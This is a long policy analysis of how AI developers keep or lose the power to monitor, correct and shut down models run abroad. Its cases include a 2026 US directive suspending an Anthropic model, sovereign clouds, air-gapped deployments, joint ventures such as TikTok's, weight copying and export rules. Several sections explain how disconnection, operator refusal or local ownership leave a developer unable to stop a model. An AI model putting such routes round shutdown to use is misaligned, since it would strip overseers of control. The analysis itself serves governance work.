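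The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The letter was an export control directive that required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

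The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, so Americans could lawfully have kept their access. Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* gives the likely reason: the company could not reliably sort users by nationality in real time. An account may identify a company and a payment card, but it does not show which employee is using it or that person's nationality. The order in effect called for closing accounts, but Anthropic could not tell which ones, so it had to remove the models instead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, advises developers and their customers to consider whether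 they need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would have let American users keep their access but done little for a service in another country, where almost no users are American.

Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, announced that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to the two models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a third-party log of service notices, records the announcement at 01:26 UTC on 13 June (9:26 pm Eastern time on 12 June), four hours and five minutes after the letter arrived. IsDown (2026), a similar service, has the same time and wording, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* also carried the announcement.

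Those four hours do not show how long the removal took, because Amazon may have cut access before posting the notice, or posted it while servers in some regions were still responding. They also include the time Anthropic spent reading the letter, taking advice and deciding that it had to cut off everyone, which may well have been most of the interval. The evidence for other clouds is thinner, and no public timestamp seems to exist for Microsoft's or Google's. The website The State of AI reported that Microsoft's services lost the models in the same way, and that running sessions failed with errors while new requests went to a weaker model.

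Fable 5 was back on Bedrock by 1 July, so Amazon's customers went without it for at most 19 days. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* found that one route into the service still returned a "does not exist" error for the model.

Even in this favourable case, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to act. Amazon had two reasons to agree. It is an American company that the same government could have ordered directly, and its chief executive had reportedly prompted the directive. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he raised the alarm. A local operator abroad would have had neither reason. It would also have received a weak case for stopping, because the letter gave no specifics of the security concern and Anthropic thought the recall unjustified. The operator could reasonably have refused to act until it saw the evidence.

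Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out the same evening. If a developer can stop a dangerous model within hours, its home government can make it stop a harmless one just as fast. Some host countries want arrangements that would leave the developer unable to obey such an order, but these would also block a recall that the developer makes for good reasons of its own. According to its statement, Anthropic did not expect Fable's safeguards to resist every attack, so it combined them with monitoring meant to "quickly detect and shut down" the attacks that succeeded. A model that the developer cannot monitor or shut down loses that layer of protection, however well its internal safeguards work.

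### Google Cloud Dedicated in France

Google says it cannot switch off Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate copy of its cloud that a local partner runs. In France the partner is S3NS, a joint venture in which the French defence and electronics company Thales holds the majority and Google is thought to hold about 20%. Google also offers a German version in preview.

S3NS's main service, PREMI3NS, has held the SecNumCloud qualification since 17 December 2025. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, grants it to cloud services that meet 276 requirements in 15 chapters (Patience, 2026, *S3NS & Sovereignty*). Most of the chapters cover the same topics as any security standard, such as access control, encryption, network security and keeping the service running in an emergency. SecNumCloud differs from other standards by also requiring protection against extraterritorial laws, which let one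 country's government reach data or companies in another. This protection depends partly on ownership, and according to Abilian, which scored S3NS on its independence, the qualification caps shareholdings in a way that rules out a takeover from outside the EU.

The pressure on Google to accept this arrangement comes mostly from buyers. French law does not require it, whereas Chinese law forced Microsoft to partner with 21Vianet. S3NS also sells a second service that runs on Google's ordinary cloud regions, with added encryption. *Trusted Cloud* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes a 2021 government doctrine that requires the French state to use the cloud by default for new digital projects, and calls SecNumCloud the cornerstone of the country's "trusted cloud". For sensitive public work, the qualification is therefore almost a condition of purchase. Private firms are free to choose it, and some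 have. Alice & Bob, which builds quantum computers and handles sensitive data related to government, picked S3NS partly because of that data.

*Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, by Google executives Gupta and Haridas, says that the partner can monitor the environment, undo Google's changes and, "in exceptional circumstances", block software updates. It also says that Google has no remote access and cannot shut down customers' workloads. If somebody cuts the connection to Google, it says, the system replaces its cryptographic keys and the partner can keep operating for up to 12 months. Any credentials Google still held would presumably stop working once the keys were replaced. Google Cloud's conference listing *The S3NS universe* adds that S3NS manages the roots of trust, the master keys that machines use to decide whose software and commands to accept.

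Google still writes the software, and an update could in principle contain a shutdown command. According to Abilian, S3NS checks every update. Its staff would probably catch a crude command, but it is less certain that they would catch a subtle one in a very large body of code. ANSSI's qualification provides some outside assurance, but nobody appears to have tested the design publicly by cutting the link and running real customers' work for months.

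Google has also promised to use "all available legal avenues" against any government order to suspend its cloud services. A host country is much safer with a supplier that cannot carry out such an order than with one that promises to contest it. Anthropic, for example, publicly contested its order while removing the models.

Gupta and Haridas do not explain why the limit is 12 months. If the software stops working after 12 months because a certificate expires, Google has a shut-off with a delay of up to a year. If 12 months is Google's estimate of how long the partner can manage without new patches and parts, Google has no shut-off, and a determined operator could continue into a second year. The difference would matter a great deal to a developer trying to recall a dangerous model, but even in the first case the delay could be about 2,000 times as long as the four hours in June.

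S3NS can stop a workload at any time, but Google would have to persuade S3NS to do it. Whether Google succeeded would depend on who was being harmed. An operator has good commercial reasons to stop a model that gives its customers' patients the wrong drug doses, but weaker reasons to stop one that works well for its customers while one of them uses it to attack companies on another continent.

So far this question has not arisen for Gemini, Google's leading family of AI models. Patience asked whether S3NS would offer it and learned in early 2026 that the catalogue planned for the second half of the year would include only open models, with Gemini to follow at an unspecified date. Customers could already load open models onto the service's Nvidia chips themselves. The developer of an open model has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it already cannot shut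 off customers' copies. France therefore has a cloud that Google says it cannot stop, but Google's best models are not yet available on it. Google decides when Gemini will be available there, as Abilian notes. Google may have commercial or technical reasons for waiting, or it may be reluctant to give up control of the model.

### Machines on the customer's premises

Gemini is already available on customers' own premises, where Google's power to stop it depends on which version of Google Distributed Cloud the customer buys. This product, which runs Google's cloud software in a customer's building, comes in a connected version and an air-gapped version with no outside network link, according to Sambi (2026) of Google. Customers choose between them based on their security needs. No host-country law dictates the choice, although a bank or ministry may have its own regulations to satisfy.

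In the connected version, the customer owns the hardware and keeps its data in the building, while Google installs and manages the software. The model runs inside encrypted virtual machines that continually send Google a signal confirming that nobody has tampered with them. Google Cloud explains that if the signal stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google presents this as a security check, but it also works as a shut-off, since Google could presumably stop the model just by no longer answering. The customer could not prevent this by unplugging the network cable, because that would stop the model too.

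Other connected products can run longer without a connection. Microsoft's Azure Local runs Azure software on the customer's machines, and a component that manages groups of servers uses certificates that last 30 days. Microsoft says a group cut off for longer may stop working, and the customer may have to delete it and set it up again. In Google's general connected product, customers' programs keep running without a connection, but by default a machine that restarts cannot rejoin the others until the connection returns, according to Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*. Customers can allow restarts without a connection for up to seven days. Under the default, a disconnected system would lose machines gradually. If each machine restarted at random once every 90 days on average, half of them would have dropped out after about 62 days.

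Software may also keep running after its licence expires. Anthos is a Google product for managing software across many machines. Once the grace period ends, its components log errors and the customer can no longer upgrade, but Google Cloud sets no limit on how long the components may keep running.

| Product | What happens when the link to the supplier is lost |
|---|---|
| Gemini on connected Google Distributed Cloud | The model stops after 30 minutes |
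| Other software on connected Google Distributed Cloud | Keeps running, but by default restarted machines cannot rejoin |
| Server groups on connected Azure Local | May stop after 30 days |
| Google Cloud Dedicated | The partner can operate for up to 12 months |
| Anthos licence check | Errors and no upgrades, but no stop |
| Air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud | Nothing, because it never needed a link |

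A short permitted silence lets the supplier stop the system quickly, but it also lets an ordinary network failure stop it. Suppose a hospital's connection fails four times a year, for an hour on average, with exponentially distributed lengths. About 61% of the failures would last more than 30 minutes, so a 30-minute limit would stop the model between two and three times a year. With a six-hour limit, an accidental stop would happen about once in a hundred years, and the supplier could still shut the system down within the same working day. Accidental stops would be more frequent in practice, because an occasional severed cable takes a week to mend. Still, a limit of a few hours would probably keep most of the developer's control and disrupt the customer much less than the 30-minute rule.

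Companies other than the developer may also control this kind of shut-off. Google's check relies on a verification service from the chipmaker Intel, and the customer must subscribe to it. An outage at Intel, or a US government order to Intel, might therefore stop a model even if both Google and the customer wanted to keep it running.

### What is left when the link is gone

Google designed the air-gapped version of Distributed Cloud to stay permanently disconnected. Gupta and Haridas state that Google cannot remotely access or shut down work running on it. They list NATO's communications agency, the German armed forces and the British defence ministry among its users. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025. According to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*, early users included three Singaporean government agencies.

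Microsoft followed in February 2026, when Phillips (2026) announced in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* that qualified customers could run large models, which he does not name, on their own hardware with no outside connection. The control plane, the software administrators use to start, stop and manage everything else, moves from Microsoft's cloud into the customer's building. The customer can then shut the system down, and Phillips mentions no way for Microsoft to do so.

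Microsoft has some control over who receives such a system. While disconnected operation of Azure Local was in preview, applicants needed an enterprise agreement with Microsoft and a valid business reason for running without a connection, and Microsoft could turn them down. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, noted that Microsoft had not specified what counted as valid and that a connection makes billing easier. Whatever the motive, this screening happens before delivery, so it can exclude a customer who already looks unreliable but does not let Microsoft respond if an approved customer becomes unreliable later.

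After delivery, the developer can ask the operator to stop the system, as Anthropic would have to with Claude Gov. Sometimes the operator is the developer's own staff. Google's air-gapped customers may appoint a third party to operate the infrastructure or leave the job to Google, in which case Google employees run the machines, though presumably in a building the customer guards. So the developer may have staff on site at a system with no network link and none at a connected one, such as S3NS's.

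The developer could also give a disconnected system an expiry date. Operators already bring in new software on a portable drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. The same drive could carry a signed licence valid for, say, 90 days. If the developer refused to issue the next one, the system would stop within 90 days, and after 45 on average if the refusal came at a random point in the cycle. But the customer controls the machine and might set back its clock or remove the licence check, so the licence would need hardware protection.

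Google has built some of that protection into a Gemini appliance that fits on a single air-gapped server. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that the customer who owns the appliance cannot extract or inspect the weights, and that the appliance must reconnect briefly to Google to load a new version of the model. These measures stop the customer from copying the model, but not from using the old version for as long as the hardware lasts.

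### When the updates stop

A developer that cannot stop a disconnected system can still refuse to update it. Under Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy*, each minor version of the air-gapped product gets one year of support from its release. Operators must install new versions within 60 days, or 120 at the latest. An operator that waits the full 120 days has 245 days of support left. After that, the version gets no more patches, though some features have an extra grace period during which the customer can still get the software needed to upgrade. Operators are contractually bound to follow the policy, but Google cannot check remotely whether they do.

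That policy does not stop an old version from running. Customers who stay on an old version of Microsoft's Azure Local can also keep using it, at least for the first few months. Version 22H2 received its last security updates on 31 May 2025, and Duppala (2025) warned in *Azure Local 22H2 Clusters* that Microsoft would begin to degrade its features around 23 February 2026, almost nine months later. Missing updates can also cause a failure without any further decision by the developer. In ordinary Azure Local, Microsoft requires customers to update one component at least once a year to keep its certificates valid and its virtual machines working properly. Ending updates for software built this way effectively shuts it off, with a delay of up to a year.

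Elsewhere the system keeps working but gets less safe. If researchers find a serious flaw in some part of it every four months on average, the chance that an unpatched copy has at least one known flaw is about 22% after a month and 95% after a year. A disconnected machine is harder to attack because the attacker needs an insider or an infected drive. But if the flaw is in the model itself, the air gap doesn't stop a legitimate user from trying a jailbreak that has been public for months.

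Hardware failures would eventually limit how long a customer cut off from Google could run the air-gapped version of Distributed Cloud. Google supplies the purpose-built machines it runs on, so the customer would have to find spare parts elsewhere or shut down working machines to repair others. The shortage could take years to matter, and a customer who expected a dispute would stock up on parts.

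Withholding updates therefore works better as commercial pressure than as a safety measure. A bank that fails an audit because its software is out of support will probably upgrade or switch supplier. An operator that wants to keep a dangerous model can accept the risk of running it without support, and a developer that has cut the operator off can't send it a safer version. Restoring the service later also takes time. Google's operators may skip patches but must install every minor version in order, so an operator that returned after two years would have to install every one it had missed before it could run the current version.

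## Joint ventures and transfer of the model to local owners

A hired operator such as 21Vianet runs a foreign company's technology under a contract and has only the powers that contract gives it. In a joint venture, the developer and local investors own a company together, so the local owners also vote on its budget, managers and plans. If that company holds the model's weights, its engineers can run the model without the developer's help and, with enough chips and data, retrain it. The developer can then lose, in a single transaction, its ability to monitor, correct and stop the system.

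A joint venture might sell subscriptions and employ the support staff while the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers. The developer's control probably depends less on how the shares are divided than on who holds the weights and whether that holder is allowed to change them.

| Who has the weights | Monitoring | Correction | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which sells access over a network | Full view, unless it agrees to less | The developer installs fixes | The developer can stop the service |
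| A hired operator, with a sealed copy it cannot extract or alter | What the operator passes on | The developer sends a new copy and the operator installs it | Needs the operator's consent, or an expiry date built in beforehand |
| A joint venture that may retrain the model | What the partners agree to share | A fix may not suit the retrained version | Needs a vote, or a lawsuit over the licence |
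| A local owner, after an outright sale | None | None | None |

Ownership shares matter in a dispute. Suppose the developer and its partner each own half of the venture, and the developer wants to withdraw a dangerous version of the model. If the partner disagrees, the vote is tied and the model keeps running, because stopping it requires a decision. To avoid this, the developer would need a founding agreement that lets it order a stop alone, and someone at the venture willing to carry out the order.

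### TikTok's American joint venture

The usual roles are reversed for TikTok, whose developer, ByteDance, is Chinese and whose host country is the United States. The AI system is its recommendation algorithm, which uses each person's past activity to choose the next video.

A 2024 American law compelled the transfer of TikTok's American business by barring companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the app in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of that business. The President had to determine that no "operational relationship" would remain between ByteDance and the American business, including any cooperation in running a recommendation algorithm. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, a court filing that challenges the eventual deal, Tan, Reid and Doe (2026) calculate that fines of up to $5,000 per user could have reached $850 billion. The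 ban on updates would also have cut off security fixes for existing users.

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began operating on 22 January 2026, after President Trump extended the deadline five times. Fortune (2026) points out that it resembles Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier proposal to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. The main difference is in ownership.

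According to Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, three managing investors each hold 15%: the American investment firm Silver Lake, the American software company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi-based fund MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the act would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Other investors hold the remaining 35.1%.

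TikTok's American joint venture retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud in the United States. It reviews the source code with Oracle's help and decides what content to remove. TikTok's global business still runs advertising, e-commerce and marketing, and manages the connections that let American users see foreign videos and reach viewers abroad. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the venture's seven board seats. ByteDance also appears to have kept ownership of the algorithm. The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* cites a December memo in which Chew indicated that ByteDance would own the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee.

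#### How separate the two companies are

Accounts of how the venture operates come from people with a stake in it. In March 2026 its general counsel wrote to the White House that the company operated independently and controlled sensitive American data, and that ByteDance's staff and systems could not directly access or retrieve that data. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relied on this letter in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), which addressed the narrow question of whether federal employees could use the app on government devices and concluded in July that they could. The next month, budget director Vought (2026) lifted the ban and notified federal agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

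The lawyers reasoned that ByteDance had not "developed" the current app, because the venture was revising its most critical component. This seems to overstate the venture's role in making the software, since retraining adjusts an algorithm to new data but can leave most of the code as its first developer wrote it. The lawyers also did not discuss the licence.

A former employee who joined the lawsuit under the pseudonym John Doe describes much closer ties. He alleges that the venture has too few engineers to run the app and relies on ByteDance's staff to maintain and develop it. He says its new data scientists write their searches of American data with help from ByteDance employees, some of them in China, and often send the results back for testing and debugging. He also says the two companies jointly approve new features, including one that collects users' precise locations.

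Doe lost his job in the reorganisation and holds ByteDance stock that he says the sale devalued. The other two petitioners own shares in TikTok's competitors, so all three would gain if a court undid the deal. In May the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the petition came too late and the investors lack standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). Neither argument addresses whether Doe's account is true. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* still listed the case as ongoing in June.

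The petitioners found, as is easy to check, that Apple's and Google's American app stores both named a ByteDance subsidiary as TikTok's publisher, and that the app had the same identification number in Apple's store in several other countries. That suggests a shared product, though it does not show who can see the data. The general counsel's letter and Doe's account of the data searches could both be accurate, because the letter rules out direct access, while Doe describes venture employees running the searches and passing on the results.

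If Doe is right, ByteDance has kept some of its ability to monitor and correct the system because the venture needs its help. TikTok told a court in 2024 that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. The company was arguing against the law and had reason to make separation sound difficult, but a large code base does take a long time to learn. A developer that transfers its model may therefore keep some practical control well after it gives up formal control, though its influence should fade as the local engineers gain experience.

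The local owners also became responsible for some faults. Days after the handover, users complained of failed searches and feeds full of irrelevant foreign videos. The venture blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre, which Oracle presumably had to fix.

#### What the licence might allow

ByteDance's only remaining way to shut off the algorithm, if it has one, is to end the licence. A termination clause could oblige the venture to stop using the algorithm, but the working copy is in Oracle's cloud, and ByteDance would probably have to sue if the venture refused to delete it. A dispute over the licence could easily take a year, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from Amazon's cloud within hours.

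In *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) gave a different reason for urging the venture to publish the terms. They worried that the licence might forbid the venture from removing content controls that the Chinese government requires, and that a bias built deep into the algorithm could survive retraining on American data. They also wanted independent researchers to be able to test the platform.

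Developers face the same uncertainty about their own safeguards. A language model's refusal to help with a cyberattack also comes from training, and a local owner might remove it deliberately or weaken it by accident while teaching the model something else. Without access to the retrained version, the developer could not find out which safeguards still worked.

### What Chinese car makers learned from their foreign partners

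For decades, China required foreign car makers to work through joint ventures, which has allowed economists to measure how much know-how reached the local partners. Under a 1994 national policy, a foreign company could own at most half of a venture and had to set up research centres and use local parts. The government lifted the ownership cap in 2022.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, estimate that these partnerships contributed 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own cars between 2001 and 2014, relative to Chinese makers without a foreign partner. Their data come from the research firm J.D. Power and cover malfunction rates and drivers' ratings for nearly all car models produced in China, according to a 2024 manuscript of the paper.

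The method tests whether a local partner's own cars share the particular strengths of its joint venture's cars. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese company Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, and Toyota's with First Auto Works (FAW) makes fuel-efficient cars. If know-how passes to the local partner, Brilliance's own cars should have unusually good engines and FAW's should have unusually good fuel economy. The comparison controls for each car's overall quality, so the pattern would not appear just because good foreign companies chose good partners. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the partner's own models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese makers' models did. This resemblance was about 17% as strong as that between two models from the same joint venture.

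Bai and colleagues tested several other explanations. The pattern persisted among ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when most local firms had too little experience for anyone to match partners by their strengths. It also appeared when the two factories were in different provinces. Patent transfers could not explain it, because the joint ventures produced very few patents. The know-how seems to have moved with workers who changed employers and through suppliers that served both sides, and it built up as the joint ventures produced more cars.

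An effect of one twelfth is modest, but it leaves out some of the knowledge that leaked. Workers also carried knowledge to Chinese companies with no foreign partner, and the comparison excludes anything that all local makers learned. A 2023 version of the study instead measured the effect relative to unrestricted foreign investment from 2007 to 2014. It estimated gains of 3.8% to 12.7% in quality and 0.9% to 3.9% in sales.

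### Copying weights and learning to train them

Carmaking know-how took years to spread, but somebody with access to a model's weights can copy them in minutes. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, so it fits on a portable drive. A network connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. The recipient needs expensive computers to run the model, but has all of its capabilities from the first day.

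Having the weights file does not give the new owner the knowledge to build a better model. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that even the Chinese companies that publish their weights keep their training data and training code private. This private part is closer than the weights to the know-how in the car study, because it lies in people's experience and working methods as well as in files. The 8.3% is therefore some guide to how fast a partner might learn to train models, but almost no guide to how fast the weights might leak.

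In the 1980s, most of the car ventures assembled cars from imported kits, and little technology passed to the Chinese side, so the 1994 policy banned the kits. A venture that only runs a sealed copy of a model is similar to a kit assembler, and its local staff would probably learn little too. A venture that retrains the model needs the weights in usable form, along with tools and advice from the developer's engineers, and its staff will learn a good deal from working with those tools and engineers.

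The risk that the weights are copied also depends on how many people have access to them. In a hypothetical venture, 20 employees could each copy the weights, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one copy is just under 10%. With only five such employees, it falls to about 2.5%. A government that wanted the weights could make copying considerably more likely. Hardware that blocks export of the weights can reduce the risk further, but it must let the venture retrain the model inside the sealed system.

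A developer can demand that the venture delete its copy of the model after a dispute but has no good way to confirm that nobody else has one. Apple avoided this risk for some functions in China by using Alibaba's model instead of handing over its own.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

A developer can run its model in a host country without giving a local owner custody of the weights if the developer or a company it trusts operates the data centre. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how often a data centre's operator is foreign. They collected data on 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, including supercomputers and cloud services as well as ordinary data centres, with existing and planned investment of $360 billion.

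The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each of 193 countries and followed the links to news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They checked every entry by hand. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used reported investment as a rough measure of computing capacity. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

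| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value. Their share of investment could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, depending on who operates the projects in the last row, and it is about 75% of the investment whose operator is known. Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operated about 53% of the total, but that figure seems to count Chinese companies' data centres inside China as foreign. Without them, it would be about 49%.

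They conclude that operators give the US government a second way to influence AI abroad, besides its export controls on chips. A country has authority over what happens on its territory, and it can also claim authority over its own companies wherever they work. Using another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, they add 48% of the remainder and arrive at a possible American reach of 76%, which they treat as a first approximation. Unlike chip controls, authority over operators can affect machines that are already installed, but using it would probably require negotiation with the host country.

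In Saudi Arabia, for example, they found both American and Chinese operators, and the American companies had invested more. The Saudi authorities could order the operator of an American-run data centre there to stop a model, or could cut off the electricity. But an American developer would be dealing with an operator under the same home government, and would not have to give the weights to a local owner. The American authorities did not allow such an arrangement for TikTok. They wanted majority American ownership, and also got an American operator.

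The operator's home government can influence an AI system through the operator, so a host country that wants to avoid that influence has a reason to require a local operator or owner.

### China's draft export controls on weights

A home government can also forbid the transfer that a host country demands. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce released Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft, written later that month, describes the licensing of advanced AI models.

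A model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test as of 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of the amount required. Four models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The third test is the hardest to apply because rankings differ, and the ministry would count specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and volume of use as well as overall performance. A model could apparently qualify by ranking tenth on one narrow measure.

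The licence would cover the weights, important versions saved during training, source code and methods for training the model or running it faster. It would not cover technology a company has already made public, so Chinese developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

The licensing rules were still a draft in late October, with a month for public comment, but a registration requirement applied at once. Until the final list takes effect, a company must register before it sells one of the listed technologies abroad, licenses it to a foreign recipient or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other kinds of transfer. The requirement also covers exports already under way.

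The third of these triggers affects joint ventures, because a host country that insists on majority local ownership requires a change of control. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities had the purchase reversed after a security review. Under the draft, they could block a change of control like this by refusing an export licence instead. The Chinese government's consent mattered for TikTok too, since Trump publicly thanked President Xi for approving that deal.

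A customer who buys access to a model sends prompts to a server in China and gets answers back, but never receives the weights. None of the three named triggers seems to cover this kind of sale, although the ministry could extend them. A Chinese developer could serve a foreign government from Beijing without a licence, as long as the foreign country allows the prompts to be sent abroad. If that country requires the data and the model to be held locally, the developer has to get a licence or give up the market.

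The developer could try to satisfy both governments by running the model in the host country with its own subsidiary and staff. But the Chinese registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk suspects this may include sharing code within a corporate group. If so, the developer could need Beijing's approval even to run the model on a server it owns and controls abroad.

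Corrections might also need an export licence. Retraining changes the weights, so a developer that has already exported one version could have to apply again for the next. An urgent fix would then have to wait for approval from a ministry at home before the host country's regulator saw it, unless the final rules exempt corrections to already licensed models.

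## Local staff, legal representatives and remote operators

A developer that sells access from its own servers keeps the weights and the ability to shut the system off, but it may still need a legal representative in the host country, a person or firm that answers to the authorities on its behalf. The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam all require some foreign AI companies to appoint one. This is probably the lightest kind of local-presence rule, because the representative handles documents and messages, and none of the three laws requires the developer to give the representative any means of changing or stopping the system.

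### Who must appoint a representative

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to appoint a local representative. One, in Article 54, covers general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, and has applied since 2 August 2025. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before it puts such a model on the market there. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the company has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for 10 years, and supplies information when the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, makes a reasoned request. Companies that publish their model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model presents systemic risks.

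Article 22 covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or education, or AI built into medical devices. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes the two sets of duties as largely identical. The representative for a high-risk system must also check the company's formal declaration that the system meets the law, and make sure the system is in the EU's database. Friedl expected the duty to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The new dates presumably apply to this duty too.

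South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, a foreign company may need a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
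- It had an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.
- The science ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to suspend or correct something.

The summary limits the duty to companies with no address or office in Korea. But a ministry official told Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, that the duty applies to OpenAI, which has a Korean subsidiary. The ministry may be treating the American parent as a separate company.

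The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires the foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a legal contact point in the country. If the system needs certification by an outside body before use, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A system counts as high-risk only if the prime minister has listed it. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) supplied the list and indicates which kind of assessment each system needs. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the decision took effect on 15 August and names 46 systems, of which 31 are in transport, seven concern ethnicity and religion, and eight are in education, healthcare, banking and litigation. The provider of a foreign chatbot outside these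 categories apparently needs no local representative.

| Law | Who needs a representative or contact | Maximum fine for having none | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 54 | Foreign providers of general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2025 |
| EU, Article 22 | Foreign providers of high-risk systems | The same | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
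| South Korea, Article 36 | Foreign AI companies above any one threshold | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
| Vietnam, Article 14 | Foreign providers of listed high-risk systems | The law leaves penalties to the government | 15 August 2026, or as late as September 2027 for systems already in use |

For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, a 3% fine in the EU would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum. If the company still has not appointed a representative in the EU, the authorities must restrict or prohibit its system, according to Friedl.

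When Son reported on Korea's rule in spring 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign AI company to have registered a representative with the ministry. OpenAI said it would comply. The official said companies were still working out how much authority a representative should have, because they worried more about the effect on their contracts and their position under international law than about the small fine. The official added that the duty already applied and that the ministry had deferred only the punishment.

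### What a representative can do when something goes wrong

The Korean representative's job is narrow. The law firm Shin & Kim lists three tasks: sending the ministry the results of safety measures for very large systems, asking it to confirm whether a system is "high-impact", and supporting safety measures for high-impact systems. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the representative as a liaison with the government.

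The representative may have little to do at present. The first task concerns systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations that also meet a technology test and a risk test. Park's *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) estimates that no Korean model and only a few American ones reach that level of computation. The other two tasks concern high-impact AI, and the ministry has acknowledged that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated driverless cars. Park is a legal scholar who has campaigned to change the act, but here he is reporting the ministry's position.

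An EU representative's stronger power is to resign. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the act, it must end its mandate and tell the authorities why. The developer then loses its official contact in the middle of a dispute. If it fails to appoint another representative, the authorities can take its model off the market. This could end in a shutdown, but only after a series of legal steps. A representative can also be fined, as Friedl points out, so a cautious one may resign before it is sure that anything is wrong.

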